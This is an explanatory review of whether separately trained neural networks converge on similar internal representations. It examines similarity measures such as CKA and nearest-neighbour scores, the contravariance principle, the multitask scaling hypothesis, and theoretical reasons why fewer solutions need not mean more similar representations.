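# Do harder and more varied tasks force learning systems onto similar representations? The contravariance principle and the multitask scaling hypothesis

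## What representational convergence is and how it is measured

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs more similarly as the networks grow larger or more capable. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between units until the network does some task well. Networks differ in design, data and objective, and training usually starts from random connection strengths, so there is no obvious reason to expect two networks to encode inputs similarly. Even two networks with nearly identical outputs may produce them through dissimilar internal activity, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Yet researchers who began comparing networks in the mid-2010s often found strong similarities, and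 a few studies found greater similarity among stronger networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

One proposed explanation for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to networks that learn many tasks and calls it the multitask scaling hypothesis. Any test of this explanation depends on how similarity is defined, and common measures can give opposite results for the same pair of networks.

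### Representations and kernels

When a network receives an input, each unit in a layer takes a numerical value. The list of those values is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Formally, a representation is a function $f$ that assigns to each input $x$ a vector $f(x)$ with one entry per unit. Modern models have thousands of units in a layer, but suppose network A has only two and represents "dog" as (10, 5), "wolf" as (10, 0) and "jellyfish" as (0, 10).

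Comparing these numbers directly with another network's makes little sense, because the first unit in one network need not correspond to the first unit in another, and the two layers may differ in size. Researchers therefore tend to compare relations between inputs. Multiplying the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" entry by entry and adding the results gives 10 × 10 + 5 × 0 = 100. The same calculation gives 50 for "dog" and "jellyfish", and 0 for "wolf" and "jellyfish". The full table of such products is the kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, which shows which inputs have similar representations in the network. Comparing two kernels measures "the similarity of similarities", as the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky told Quanta Magazine.

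Network B puts "dog" at (2, 11), "wolf" at (6, 8) and "jellyfish" at (−8, 6). None of its vectors resembles A's, but its kernel is identical, because B is A with every vector rotated by about 53 degrees. Network C is A with the second unit's values multiplied by ten, which puts "dog" at (10, 50), "wolf" at (10, 0) and "jellyfish" at (0, 100).

### Four measures of alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which two networks represent the same inputs similarly, and it always depends on the measure used. The loosest measure in common use is affine equivalence, which holds when a linear map plus a constant shift turns one representation into the other for every input, $f_B(x) = T f_A(x) + a$. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call this weak alignment and require the map to send different vectors to different vectors. Neuroscientists use an approximate version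 when they fit brain recordings with weighted sums of a network's units.

Affine equivalence disregards rotation, stretching and skewing, so two equivalent networks can still place different inputs close together. The test is also uninformative when there are few inputs. An affine map can carry any triangle onto any other, so two-unit networks automatically pass on three inputs unless the three points lie on a line. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any similarity score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value to every full-rank representation.

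Their alternative was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith and colleagues argued that stretching ought to count as a difference, since training is sensitive to scale and networks trained from different random starts tend to share their largest directions of variation. CKA first subtracts each unit's average and then scores how well the two kernels match, entry by entry. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred representations, one row per input, the usual linear version is

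$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, reordering its units or rescaling all of them together leaves it unchanged. Every pair of inputs contributes, however unrelated, and the directions in which the representations vary most dominate the result.

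The mutual nearest-neighbour score is more selective. For each input $i$, one finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each network and takes the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

The score does not depend on distances, the order of the neighbours within the list, or anything beyond the list. Huh and colleagues adopted it after CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. That argument is reasonable, but the best-known evidence for convergence still rests on a measure chosen partly because it shows convergence more clearly. The score also varies with the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of about 1,000 inputs is the closest 1%, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

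Axis alignment compares networks unit by unit. Two networks are axis-aligned if their units can be paired one to one so that each pair matches, ignoring the order of the units and the scale of their responses. Yamins and Nayebi call this strong alignment and use the fraction of matched units as a score. Researchers don't expect exact matches in practice, so they look for correlations. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran 627 sentences through 12 language models, paired each unit of one model with its best-correlated unit in another, and checked the pairing on held-back sentences. The average correlation was 0.27. It fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's representation, which preserves every distance between inputs. The drop is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models they tested, and CKA cannot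 detect it. For vision and other networks, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) likewise reports that the response patterns of single units match across networks more often than expected by chance.

The three toy networks show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | A against B (rotated) | A against C (one unit stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Affine equivalence | equivalent | equivalent |
| CKA | 1 | 0.92 |
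| Nearest-neighbour score, k = 1, closeness by angle | 1 | 0.67 |
| Axis alignment | 0 of 2 units | 2 of 2 units |

In network C the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "jellyfish", although every unit in C perfectly matches a unit in A. So the four measures run only roughly from loose to strict. By strictness alone, CKA and the neighbour score are in the wrong order, because networks whose kernels match perfectly must also have matching neighbourhoods, but networks with matching neighbourhoods can still differ in the distances between items.

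### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations for each of 19 image-classification tasks from a standard benchmark, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed neighbour scores within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours. Models that solved more tasks had representations more like one another's.

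This is the observation that the multitask scaling hypothesis most directly addresses, but it is a correlation, because Huh and colleagues counted the tasks that the finished models could handle and did not vary the number of tasks they trained on. The mix of models is also uneven. Of the 78, 49 are small networks of one design, nearly all trained on different image sets, some of them synthetic, and 17 belong to a newer family that includes some very large models. Similar designs or training photographs among the strong models could produce at least some of the same pattern.

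The second result concerned vision and language models, which take different kinds of input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They computed one kernel from the vision model's representations of the pictures and another from the language model's representations of the captions, and reported the best match among all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better had neighbourhoods more similar to those of the vision models, and better vision models also matched language models more closely.

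The agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four authors, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carry very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words.

### What the 2026 re-examinations changed

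Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between two unrelated representations averages above zero. This chance level rises with the ratio of units to inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also favors deeper networks, because they have more pairs that could match by chance.

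Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by shuffling the inputs, so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, and repeating the entire calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set zero on the corrected scale at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and kept a perfect match at 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Although some correlation remained for CKA, they found no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size, and concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on global geometry.

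In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute the word "local". They note that CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs, and it depends on numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are neighbours. To separate these differences, they built a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks shared. This score also rose with model size after correction, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the same 204 pairs was 0.97. When they also required the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to match, alignment shrank and the trend with size flattened.

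So distances seem to be what fails to converge. It is less clear how "global" the shared part is, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so some of the agreement between the two scores is built in.

Another problem is that scores from a small pool of images may reflect only coarse agreement. Among 1,024 pictures, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the neighbour count at ten and enlarged the pool to 15 million. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it held steady when they set the neighbour count to 1% of the pool. Together, these results suggest that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Pairs of models that take the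 same kind of input scored much higher in the enlarged pools, between 0.35 and 0.62.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the 2024 trend when measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The captions may partly explain this. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.46 between general-knowledge scores and alignment on the Wikipedia captions, and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Neighbour scores on better captions exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they too used pools of 1,024 pairs, so their result does not resolve the objection about fine detail.

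Most of this criticism concerns comparisons between vision and language models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the year's critiques do not challenge the finding that alignment among models of the same kind grows with scale, and reports confirming that trend again. Task-based explanations are also easiest to test on models of the same kind, because the networks being compared receive identical inputs.

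Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for convergence: fewer representations work for all tasks as the number of tasks grows, larger networks have the capacity to reach a common optimum, and deep networks are biased toward simple solutions. This report examines the first explanation.

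## The argument that demanding tasks leave few solutions

The contravariance principle came out of neuroscience research on how the brain recognises objects. Monkeys and humans do this with a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. Neurons near its start respond to edges, while activity at its far end, in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, distinguishes a face from a chair at almost any angle or size. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded the responses of 168 sites in monkey IT cortex to 5,760 images, each with an object on an unrelated background. They ran the same images through thousands of artificial neural networks and gave each network two scores. The first was its accuracy at sorting the objects into eight categories. The second was how well a weighted sum of its output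 units, fitted to each site's responses, predicted that site's responses to new images.

Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs, and 0.78 when the researchers searched for designs that performed well, without using brain data. Their best network predicted 48.5% of the non-noise variation in IT responses, nearly double the figure for the best of the other models they tested. It also predicted these responses better than a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category, so accurate categorisation can't be the whole explanation. Among the large, highly accurate models developed since, better recognition no longer reliably brings better prediction of brain activity.

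In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Cao and the neuroscientist Yamins, first author of the 2014 study, asked why training on object recognition should produce anything like a brain. Yamins had already stated the contravariance principle in nearly the same words in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* (2019). The journal version of the joint paper is *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024).

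Cao and Yamins picture every possible setting of a network's connections as a point on a landscape, with height representing performance. If there is one peak and all the good solutions are near it, any system that performs the task had to have roughly the features it has. If there are many scattered peaks, a system's features are mostly due to chance events in its history. They take the brain results as a sign that object recognition is closer to the single-peak case.

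### The no-miracles argument

Critics have objected that the networks merely fit curves to brain data, since comparing a network with neurons involves fitting weights. Cao and Yamins reply with an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, a network's success in predicting neurons it had never encountered would be a miracle if the constraints that shaped the network were unrelated to those that shaped the brain.

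The argument has force only when the prediction could easily have failed. Cao and Yamins illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Watson and Crick's model of DNA fitted a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs, and a molecule with a very different structure would probably have produced a different pattern. Cao and Yamins consider IT activity just as hard to predict, because the correct layer of a trained network predicted it better than many alternatives, including untrained networks, shallower networks, other layers of the same network, and neurons from other brain areas.

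The first version of their preprint includes an objection from another philosopher, Colin Howson. He argues that the no-miracles argument assumes false theories rarely predict well, and that the realist has to justify this assumption. The failed alternatives partly justify it here. They make it likely that the network and the brain share something important, but what they share could be the layered architecture as much as the task. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks of a good design often predict neural activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The 2014 study likewise concluded that neither the architecture nor good performance was enough without the other.

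### Four evolutionary histories

Cao and Yamins explain the resemblance as a case of convergent evolution. Swimming fins evolved separately in several lineages, and they are alike in the ways that matter for swimming but differ in their details. Training a network, like evolution, is a search for something that works. The network's architecture corresponds to the animal's anatomy, the training objective to fitness, and the learning rule to natural selection, development and learning.

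Similar designs don't always mean that the task forced them, however. Cao and Yamins distinguish four histories:

| History | Designs that could do the task | Designs that evolved | Reason to expect a trained network to resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | one, reachable by one evolutionary path | that one | yes |
| Convergent | all similar | similar ones in distant lineages | yes |
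| Contingent | several very different ones | one, by historical accident | no |
| Multiple | several very different ones | several very different ones | no |

It is hard to tell from animals whether a design was the only one that could have worked or one of several, because both histories leave a single design. The design's long survival isn't enough to distinguish them, since it may reflect strong selection, as biologists usually assume, or genes and development that make other designs hard to evolve.

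Artificial networks help with this problem because they don't inherit the lineage's history. If a network trained on the task still comes to resemble the brain, contingency becomes a less plausible explanation. Cao and Yamins stress that the best models of the brain came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew little neuroscience. But those engineers used a type of network that descends from 1960s ideas about the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance was there from the start and the test is only partly independent.

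### What makes one task harder than another

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. With the architecture fixed, and with $S(A)$ for the set of networks that perform A to a given standard, the condition is

$$S(A)\subseteq S(B).$$

A therefore has no more solutions than B. "Contravariant" here means that the solution set gets smaller as the task gets harder.

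In a thought experiment, Cao and Yamins compare two visual tasks. One is to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. The other is to tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a grey background. A network could do the second by detecting corners, by measuring how much of the picture is dark, or perhaps by checking a few well-chosen pixels. None of these methods would be much use for recognising 1,000 kinds of object in varied poses and lighting. Far fewer networks can do the first task, so Cao and Yamins expect any two that succeed at it to have more in common than two that succeed at the second.

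Strictly speaking, the example doesn't fit the definition, because a network with 1,000 outputs for kinds of object has no output for "circle" and so doesn't solve the shapes task as it stands. The definition works if "solves" means that a simple classifier added to the network could read the answer off its representation. Networks are then compared by what their representations make available, which is also how Huh and colleagues tested their 78 vision models.

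The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. A speech recogniser can't play chess and a chess program can't transcribe speech, so neither task is harder than the other in this sense. Experimenters who want to vary difficulty therefore often need another scale. Cao and Yamins themselves use a looser criterion when they call object recognition difficult partly because researchers tried many approaches that failed. Those failures show that engineers had trouble finding solutions, but they don't show that few solutions exist, because even a common kind of solution can be hard to find if nobody knows where to look.

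### Which part is a tautology

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. They are right as far as the number of solutions is concerned. Adding a requirement can't add networks to the set that meets all the requirements, so no experiment could refute this part of the principle.

Cao and Yamins use "dispersion" for both the size of a solution set and how much its members vary, but the definition guarantees only that the set doesn't grow. It doesn't determine how similar the remaining members are, or whether any particular task is demanding enough to leave only similar ones. Cao and Yamins accept the second point, and call it an empirical question whether the demands on a species are strong enough to tightly constrain its solution. They describe their research strategy as a heuristic that won't work in every situation, and they don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

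Even ImageNet allows more than one network design. Yamins pointed out in the 2019 chapter that very deep networks built from simple repeated blocks reach about the same accuracy as shallower networks with more complicated blocks. The two designs might still represent pictures similarly, but their similar accuracy doesn't establish that they do.

Cao and Yamins also expect solutions to be alike only in "functionally relevant ways" and allow them to differ in others. This makes sense for fins, but it risks being circular. If researchers decide which features are relevant by looking for the ones that successful networks share, the prediction can't fail. They have to choose the measure of alignment before they look at the results, and section 1's toy networks show how much the results depend on that choice.

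### The advice for experiments

Cao and Yamins use the principle to recommend starting with a hard, natural task, both when training networks and when choosing the images on which to compare them with brains. Neuroscientists commonly study the simplest version of a task thoroughly before moving to realistic ones. Cao and Yamins warn that a simplified task may allow "many spurious solutions". Several quite different models would then fit the data, and researchers could not tell from the experiment which of them resembles the brain.

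They would accept lower scores on the hard task in exchange for a better model of the brain. This goes slightly beyond the argument, because a network that performs a hard task badly isn't a solution to that task. The advice also assumes that partial success on a hard task constrains a network more than full success on an easy one, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the definition.

Using a smaller network also reduces the number of possible solutions. A network with many spare units can produce the same behaviour in many different ways, so Cao and Yamins think the approach works best with networks just large enough for the task. They cite the fruit fly, which tracks its heading with a small and apparently near-optimal circuit, but add that lessons from such circuits may not carry over to the larger networks that more sophisticated abilities require. Yamins and Nayebi's 2026 paper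 gives a mathematical version of the principle, explicitly for a fixed architecture size.

### Every task and every example as a constraint

Huh and colleagues credit the principle to Cao and Yamins. Their multitask scaling hypothesis holds that fewer representations are competent for $N$ tasks than for some smaller number $M$, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions. If $R(T_i)$ is the set of representations that are good enough for task $T_i$, a model that must handle all $N$ tasks is limited to the overlap:

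$$R(T_1)\cap R(T_2)\cap\dots\cap R(T_N).$$

Suppose a network has to represent a dog, a wolf and a jellyfish, and its only task is to pick out the jellyfish. It can give the dog and the wolf the same vector. If it must also pick out the tame animal, it needs different vectors for the dog and the wolf. A third task, picking out the animal that lives in the sea, rules out no further representations, because the jellyfish is again the answer.

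So an extra task can leave the solution set unchanged. Huh and colleagues write that the set must shrink in proportion as tasks and data increase, but the overlap guarantees only that it won't grow. That guarantee also applies only when tasks are added to an existing list. Ten easy tasks may rule out fewer solutions than one hard task that isn't among them.

Huh and colleagues treat each training example as a constraint too. A network trained on a few photographs might recognise cows by the grass behind them, but adding a photograph of a cow on a beach would count against that shortcut. They argue that a model trained on enough data has to capture the statistical structure of the process that produced the data, and that the fewer solutions that remain therefore generalise better to new cases.

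Under this way of counting, some familiar training methods look like many tasks at once. A language model trained to predict the next word has to continue many kinds of text. Finishing "the capital of Peru is" requires geography, finishing "seven times eight is" requires arithmetic, and finishing the last page of a detective story may require working out who did it. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and different vectors to unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues cite work showing that the distances between these vectors are useful for many classification tasks. They also count masked autoencoding as many tasks, because the network fills in randomly hidden parts of an image and each choice of what to hide is a new task.

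They suggest that such objectives constrain a network more than a single task does, such as ImageNet classification. For Cao and Yamins, the same task is the standard example of a highly constraining one. The two positions are compatible, but comparing them shows that the number of tasks depends on how one describes them. Sorting pictures into 1,000 categories can be described as one task or as 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, and the description makes no difference to which networks succeed. The important quantity is the number of representations the training rules out, which neither paper offers a way to measure.

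The two papers differ more sharply on model size. Cao and Yamins want networks with little spare capacity, whereas the general models that Huh and colleagues discuss have been getting larger as well as taking on more tasks. A larger architecture can implement more functions, and each in more ways, so adding units creates solutions even as adding tasks removes them. The overlap argument therefore doesn't establish whether a bigger, more general model has fewer solutions. The multitask hypothesis can't explain convergence with scale by itself, so Huh and colleagues also rely on two other explanations, capacity and the bias toward simple solutions.

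### The same task, or different tasks about the same world

The contravariance principle and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis are related but make different predictions, although Nayebi (2026), in the Stanford lecture *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, called the latter "the AI version of Contravariance". Cao and Yamins make a claim about learners that face the same hard task. They expect learners with different tasks and resources to arrive at different solutions, and they use this to explain part of the remaining difference between networks and primates. Huh and colleagues want to explain why a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text become more alike even though they share no training examples.

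The overlap argument doesn't show that networks trained on different kinds of tasks will form similar representations, because two small sets of solutions can be far apart. For example, one group of networks might be trained on hundreds of tasks about how animals look and move, and another on hundreds of tasks about their ancestry. The networks in the first group might all place the dolphin near the shark, while those in the second might all place it near the cow. More tasks of the same kind could make each group more uniform without making the two groups more alike.

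The groups might still converge in two ways. First, their lists of tasks could grow until each included both appearance and ancestry. The groups would then face largely the same demands, and the argument about learners on the same task would apply. Second, even separate lists might require the same underlying knowledge. For example, predicting well enough how an animal moves takes knowledge of its skeleton, which reflects its ancestry. Only the second possibility makes convergence across different tasks a separate claim, and testing it requires tasks that don't overlap.

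Huh and colleagues support their claim with the idea that pictures and text are different records of one world. They prove a result for a simplified case. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own format without losing or merging any. A contrastive learner receives records in one format and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions the best representation for this has the kernel

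$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)},$$

plus a constant, where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$. If thunder occurs at 1% of all moments but at 20% of moments close to lightning, the ratio is 20 and the entry for the pair is about 3. These probabilities belong to the events and don't depend on the format, so a learner that has only pictures and a learner that has only words arrive at the same kernel, up to the constant.

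As an illustration, Huh and colleagues calculated how often colours occur together in images and compared the result with representations that language models had learned from text. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. But colour is an unusually simple domain, and real sensors lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

The proof also has little to do with the number or difficulty of tasks. Both learners have the same objective and differ only in the format of their data. The proof shows how a shared world could produce shared representations, but it doesn't cover learners whose objectives require different information about that world. Huh and colleagues exempt systems built for a single special purpose, but the argument from a shared task does not, since two specialised systems with the same hard task should still come to resemble each other.

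### The premises of each argument

For learners on the same task, the argument needs these steps:

1. For a fixed architecture and standard of performance, each task has a set of solutions.
2. If every solution to task A also solves task B, then A has no more solutions than B. This is true by definition.
3. Some tasks are so demanding that their remaining solutions represent inputs in similar ways. This is an empirical claim, and it depends on the measure of alignment.
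4. The learners being compared have sufficiently similar architectures, and both actually reach solutions to the task.
5. Therefore, two learners that master the same sufficiently demanding task will represent inputs similarly, even if they started from different places.

For learners on different tasks, it needs more:

1. Adding a task or a training example never enlarges the set of representations that a given architecture can use. This is true by definition.
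2. As models become more general, new tasks and data rule out representations faster than larger architectures add them, or else training favours the same few among those available.
3. The tasks and data of different general learners all depend on one world, and each learner's data carry enough information about it.
4. Any sufficiently broad set of tasks about that world requires much the same knowledge of its structure, even if two sets have no task in common.
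5. Representations that capture the same structure are similar by the chosen measure of alignment.
6. Therefore, learners trained on different sets of tasks will represent inputs more and more similarly as those sets become broader.

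## Why fewer solutions need not mean more similar representations

The step from fewer solutions to more similar ones can fail even when a task is demanding and every network performs it perfectly.

### A few solutions can be far apart

Suppose five people cross a field, and halfway across they are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10 metres from its left edge. The average distance between two of their paths is 4 metres. Now suppose there is a pond in the middle. Crossing without getting wet is a harder task in Cao and Yamins's sense, because every path that does so also solves the original task of crossing the field. Only the paths at 0 and 10 metres avoid the pond, so there are fewer solutions, but the average distance between them has risen to 10 metres.

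Paclet and Duprat (2026) challenge the contravariance principle in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, which examines how the nervous system controls muscles. Many different patterns of commands can produce the same movement, and the principle suggests that the most demanding movements should have the least varied commands. Paclet and Duprat object that variety depends on how much the solutions differ rather than on how many there are, so a few very different solutions offer more variety than many near-copies. They also see a reason to expect more varied commands for demanding movements, because these engage the whole circuit and more of its parts contribute. They present no new data and leave the question to measurement.

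Circuits with very different connection strengths can pass the same strict test. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of a small nerve circuit that produces a rhythm in crustaceans, and checked each one against 15 criteria taken from recordings of real animals. Only about 2% passed, yet the connection strengths in those circuits varied by a factor of about 100. One connection was weak in all of them, so the criteria did constrain the connections to some extent. But the criteria required similar activity, so this is better evidence about parameters than about representations.

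A harder task can't increase the largest distance between solutions, which is 10 metres in the field both with and without the pond. If a task is so demanding that all its solutions lie within 1 metre of one another, adding requirements can't leave any two farther apart than that. Before that point, though, the average distance can rise or fall, and studies of trained networks usually report averages. Removing paths at random would leave the expected average distance at 4 metres.

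So the principle predicts rising alignment only if hard tasks remove mainly the unusual solutions. This is plausible in Cao and Yamins's example of telling two shapes apart, but it need not hold for hard tasks in general.

### One function, many representations

A task constrains what a network computes, which leaves open how the network represents its inputs along the way. Suppose two networks must keep track of an object's size, brightness, speed and temperature, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The first network has one unit for each property. The second is the same except that its size unit responds ten times as strongly. A later layer can compute any weighted sum of the four properties from either network, since it only has to divide its weight on size by ten in the second. The networks therefore solve all the same linear tasks, and they are both affinely equivalent and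 axis-aligned. Their linear CKA is nevertheless only

$$\frac{10^2+1+1+1}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{10^4+1+1+1}}=\frac{103}{200.03}\approx 0.51.$$

No additional linear task could rule out either network, because both already solve every such task. Requiring more properties even allows CKA to fall further. As the size unit's response grows without limit, CKA falls towards 0.5 with four properties and towards 0.1 with 100.

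Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in linear networks with two layers of connections. Such a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to form a representation, and then multiplies that by $W_2$ to produce an output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x,$$

so the first layer can recode the representation and the second can undo the recoding. Braun and colleagues derived equations for every network that performs a given task as well as possible, and found that the representations can take almost any form. In one demonstration the task was to place items in a hierarchy of categories. They picked an optimal network whose representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

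Besides recoding the same information, a network can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. No affine map can then recover that network's representation from one that lacks the extra information, so a looser measure of similarity doesn't completely answer the objection. In their simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's representations from another's, much as neuroscientists do when they compare networks with brains. How well this worked depended more on which kinds of solution they compared than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

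Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. They showed that a broad class of changes to the weights that preserve the output comes down to three operations on the hidden units:

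- adding units whose effects on the output cancel out or are zero
- copying a unit and sharing its outgoing weight between the copies
- rescaling a unit's response and adjusting its outgoing weight to compensate

All three can change the kernel, because the kernel is a sum of contributions from individual units. For instance, copying a unit doubles its contribution.

Theiss and colleagues proved that, with enough spare units, a network's kernel can range from almost perfect correlation with any chosen reference kernel to almost perfect anti-correlation, without changing the network's output for any input. The proof covers a common type of unit and requires, roughly, no more test inputs than input dimensions. For ten test inputs, 44 spare units are enough. For 1,000, the same formula gives 499,499, far more than a normal layer has, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical comparison on 1,000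 images could vary this much.

Both papers describe which solutions exist, but include little about which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues also made the activity of a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits form a picture of an elephant, without changing the network's answer for any training image. This took a second round of optimisation. Before that, after ordinary training from small random weights, the network's representations reflected the digit classes.

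Braun and colleagues also found that random noise in the connections removes this freedom. If a network represents a property with very strong activity, noise in the second layer's weights has a large effect. If the activity is very weak, the second layer needs large weights, which amplify noise from the first layer. Among optimal two-layer linear networks, those least affected by such noise all have the same kernel, which depends only on the training data. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does requiring low error on new data. That last result weakens one reason for expecting convergence. Huh and colleagues argue that the solutions left after training on enough data generalise better, but in these networks good generalisation doesn't favour any particular representation.

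Theiss and colleagues proved a similar result for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights share one kernel, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

Two networks can solve the same task with different functions. The XOR task is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Theiss and colleagues trained networks on it from random starts and found six solutions with just two hidden units, which fell into two families. The families agree on the four inputs in the task but differ on values in between, and their kernels are almost uncorrelated. Requiring the smallest weights leaves one kernel per function but doesn't determine which function a network learns. Cao and Yamins would expect such disagreement on a task this easy, so the example would count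 against their view only if the same split appeared on hard tasks.

### Tasks that no one can rank

Cao and Yamins's definition leaves most pairs of tasks unranked, so researchers often can't use it to predict which of two tasks will produce more similar networks. They can't use it to tell, for example, whether recognising 1,000 kinds of object leaves fewer solutions than predicting the next word of a text. They could rank the two by error rate or training time instead, but then they would lose the guarantee that the harder task has no more solutions than the easier one.

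Experimenters can avoid the problem by building nested tasks. Every network that classifies at least 95% of a set of images correctly also classifies at least 90% correctly, so raising the standard always produces a harder task in the required sense. Adding a second task to the first does the same. The logic still holds for these comparisons, though they are narrower than what people usually mean when they call a task hard.

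Even so, one task may contain another only for networks of a certain size. A small network might be able to sort 1,000 kinds of object only by detecting edges and shapes, which would also help it tell a circle from a square. A much larger network could memorise its training photographs instead. If it were tested only on those photographs, it would pass without representing anything useful about circles.

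Yamins and Nayebi propose a scale that applies to every task. For a fixed network design, they measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of units whose nonlinear effects the task requires:

$$m_\ell(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\text{a network with at most }k\text{ used units in layer }\ell\text{ has loss}\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Here loss is the network's error on the task, and a unit counts as used if its nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task's inputs. The scale agrees with the original definition when tasks are nested, since removing solutions can't lower the minimum. For other pairs of tasks, a higher minimum doesn't imply fewer solutions. The minimum is also hard to find, because a successful network with 50 used units shows only that the minimum is 50 or less.

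### Spare capacity

A larger network can undo the effect of a harder task. Linear networks make it possible to count how the two combine. Suppose the inputs vary in 100 independent dimensions, and each task is to report a different weighted sum of them. Take a network with $h$ hidden units and $r$ such tasks, where $r$ is no larger than $h$ and $h$ is no larger than 100. The number of independent directions in which the first layer's weights can change while every task stays solvable is

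$$h^2+(h-r)(100-h).$$

The first term counts ways of recoding the same information, which we ignore when we compare representations up to an affine map. The second term counts differences in what information the network keeps, which no affine map can remove.

| Hidden units | Tasks | Free directions | Free directions that affine maps can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 910 | 810 |
| 10 | 5 | 550 | 450 |
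| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 40 | 20 | 2,800 | 1,200 |

With ten hidden units, the tasks work as Cao and Yamins expect. Ten tasks use up the layer's capacity, and all the remaining solutions are affinely equivalent. Doubling the number of units restores most of the lost freedom. If a network always has twice as many units as tasks, going from 5 tasks to 10 and then 20 raises the last column from 450 to 800 and then 1,200. So a network that takes on more tasks can end up with more ways of doing them. (The last column eventually falls again, because a layer with 100 units can keep the whole input.)

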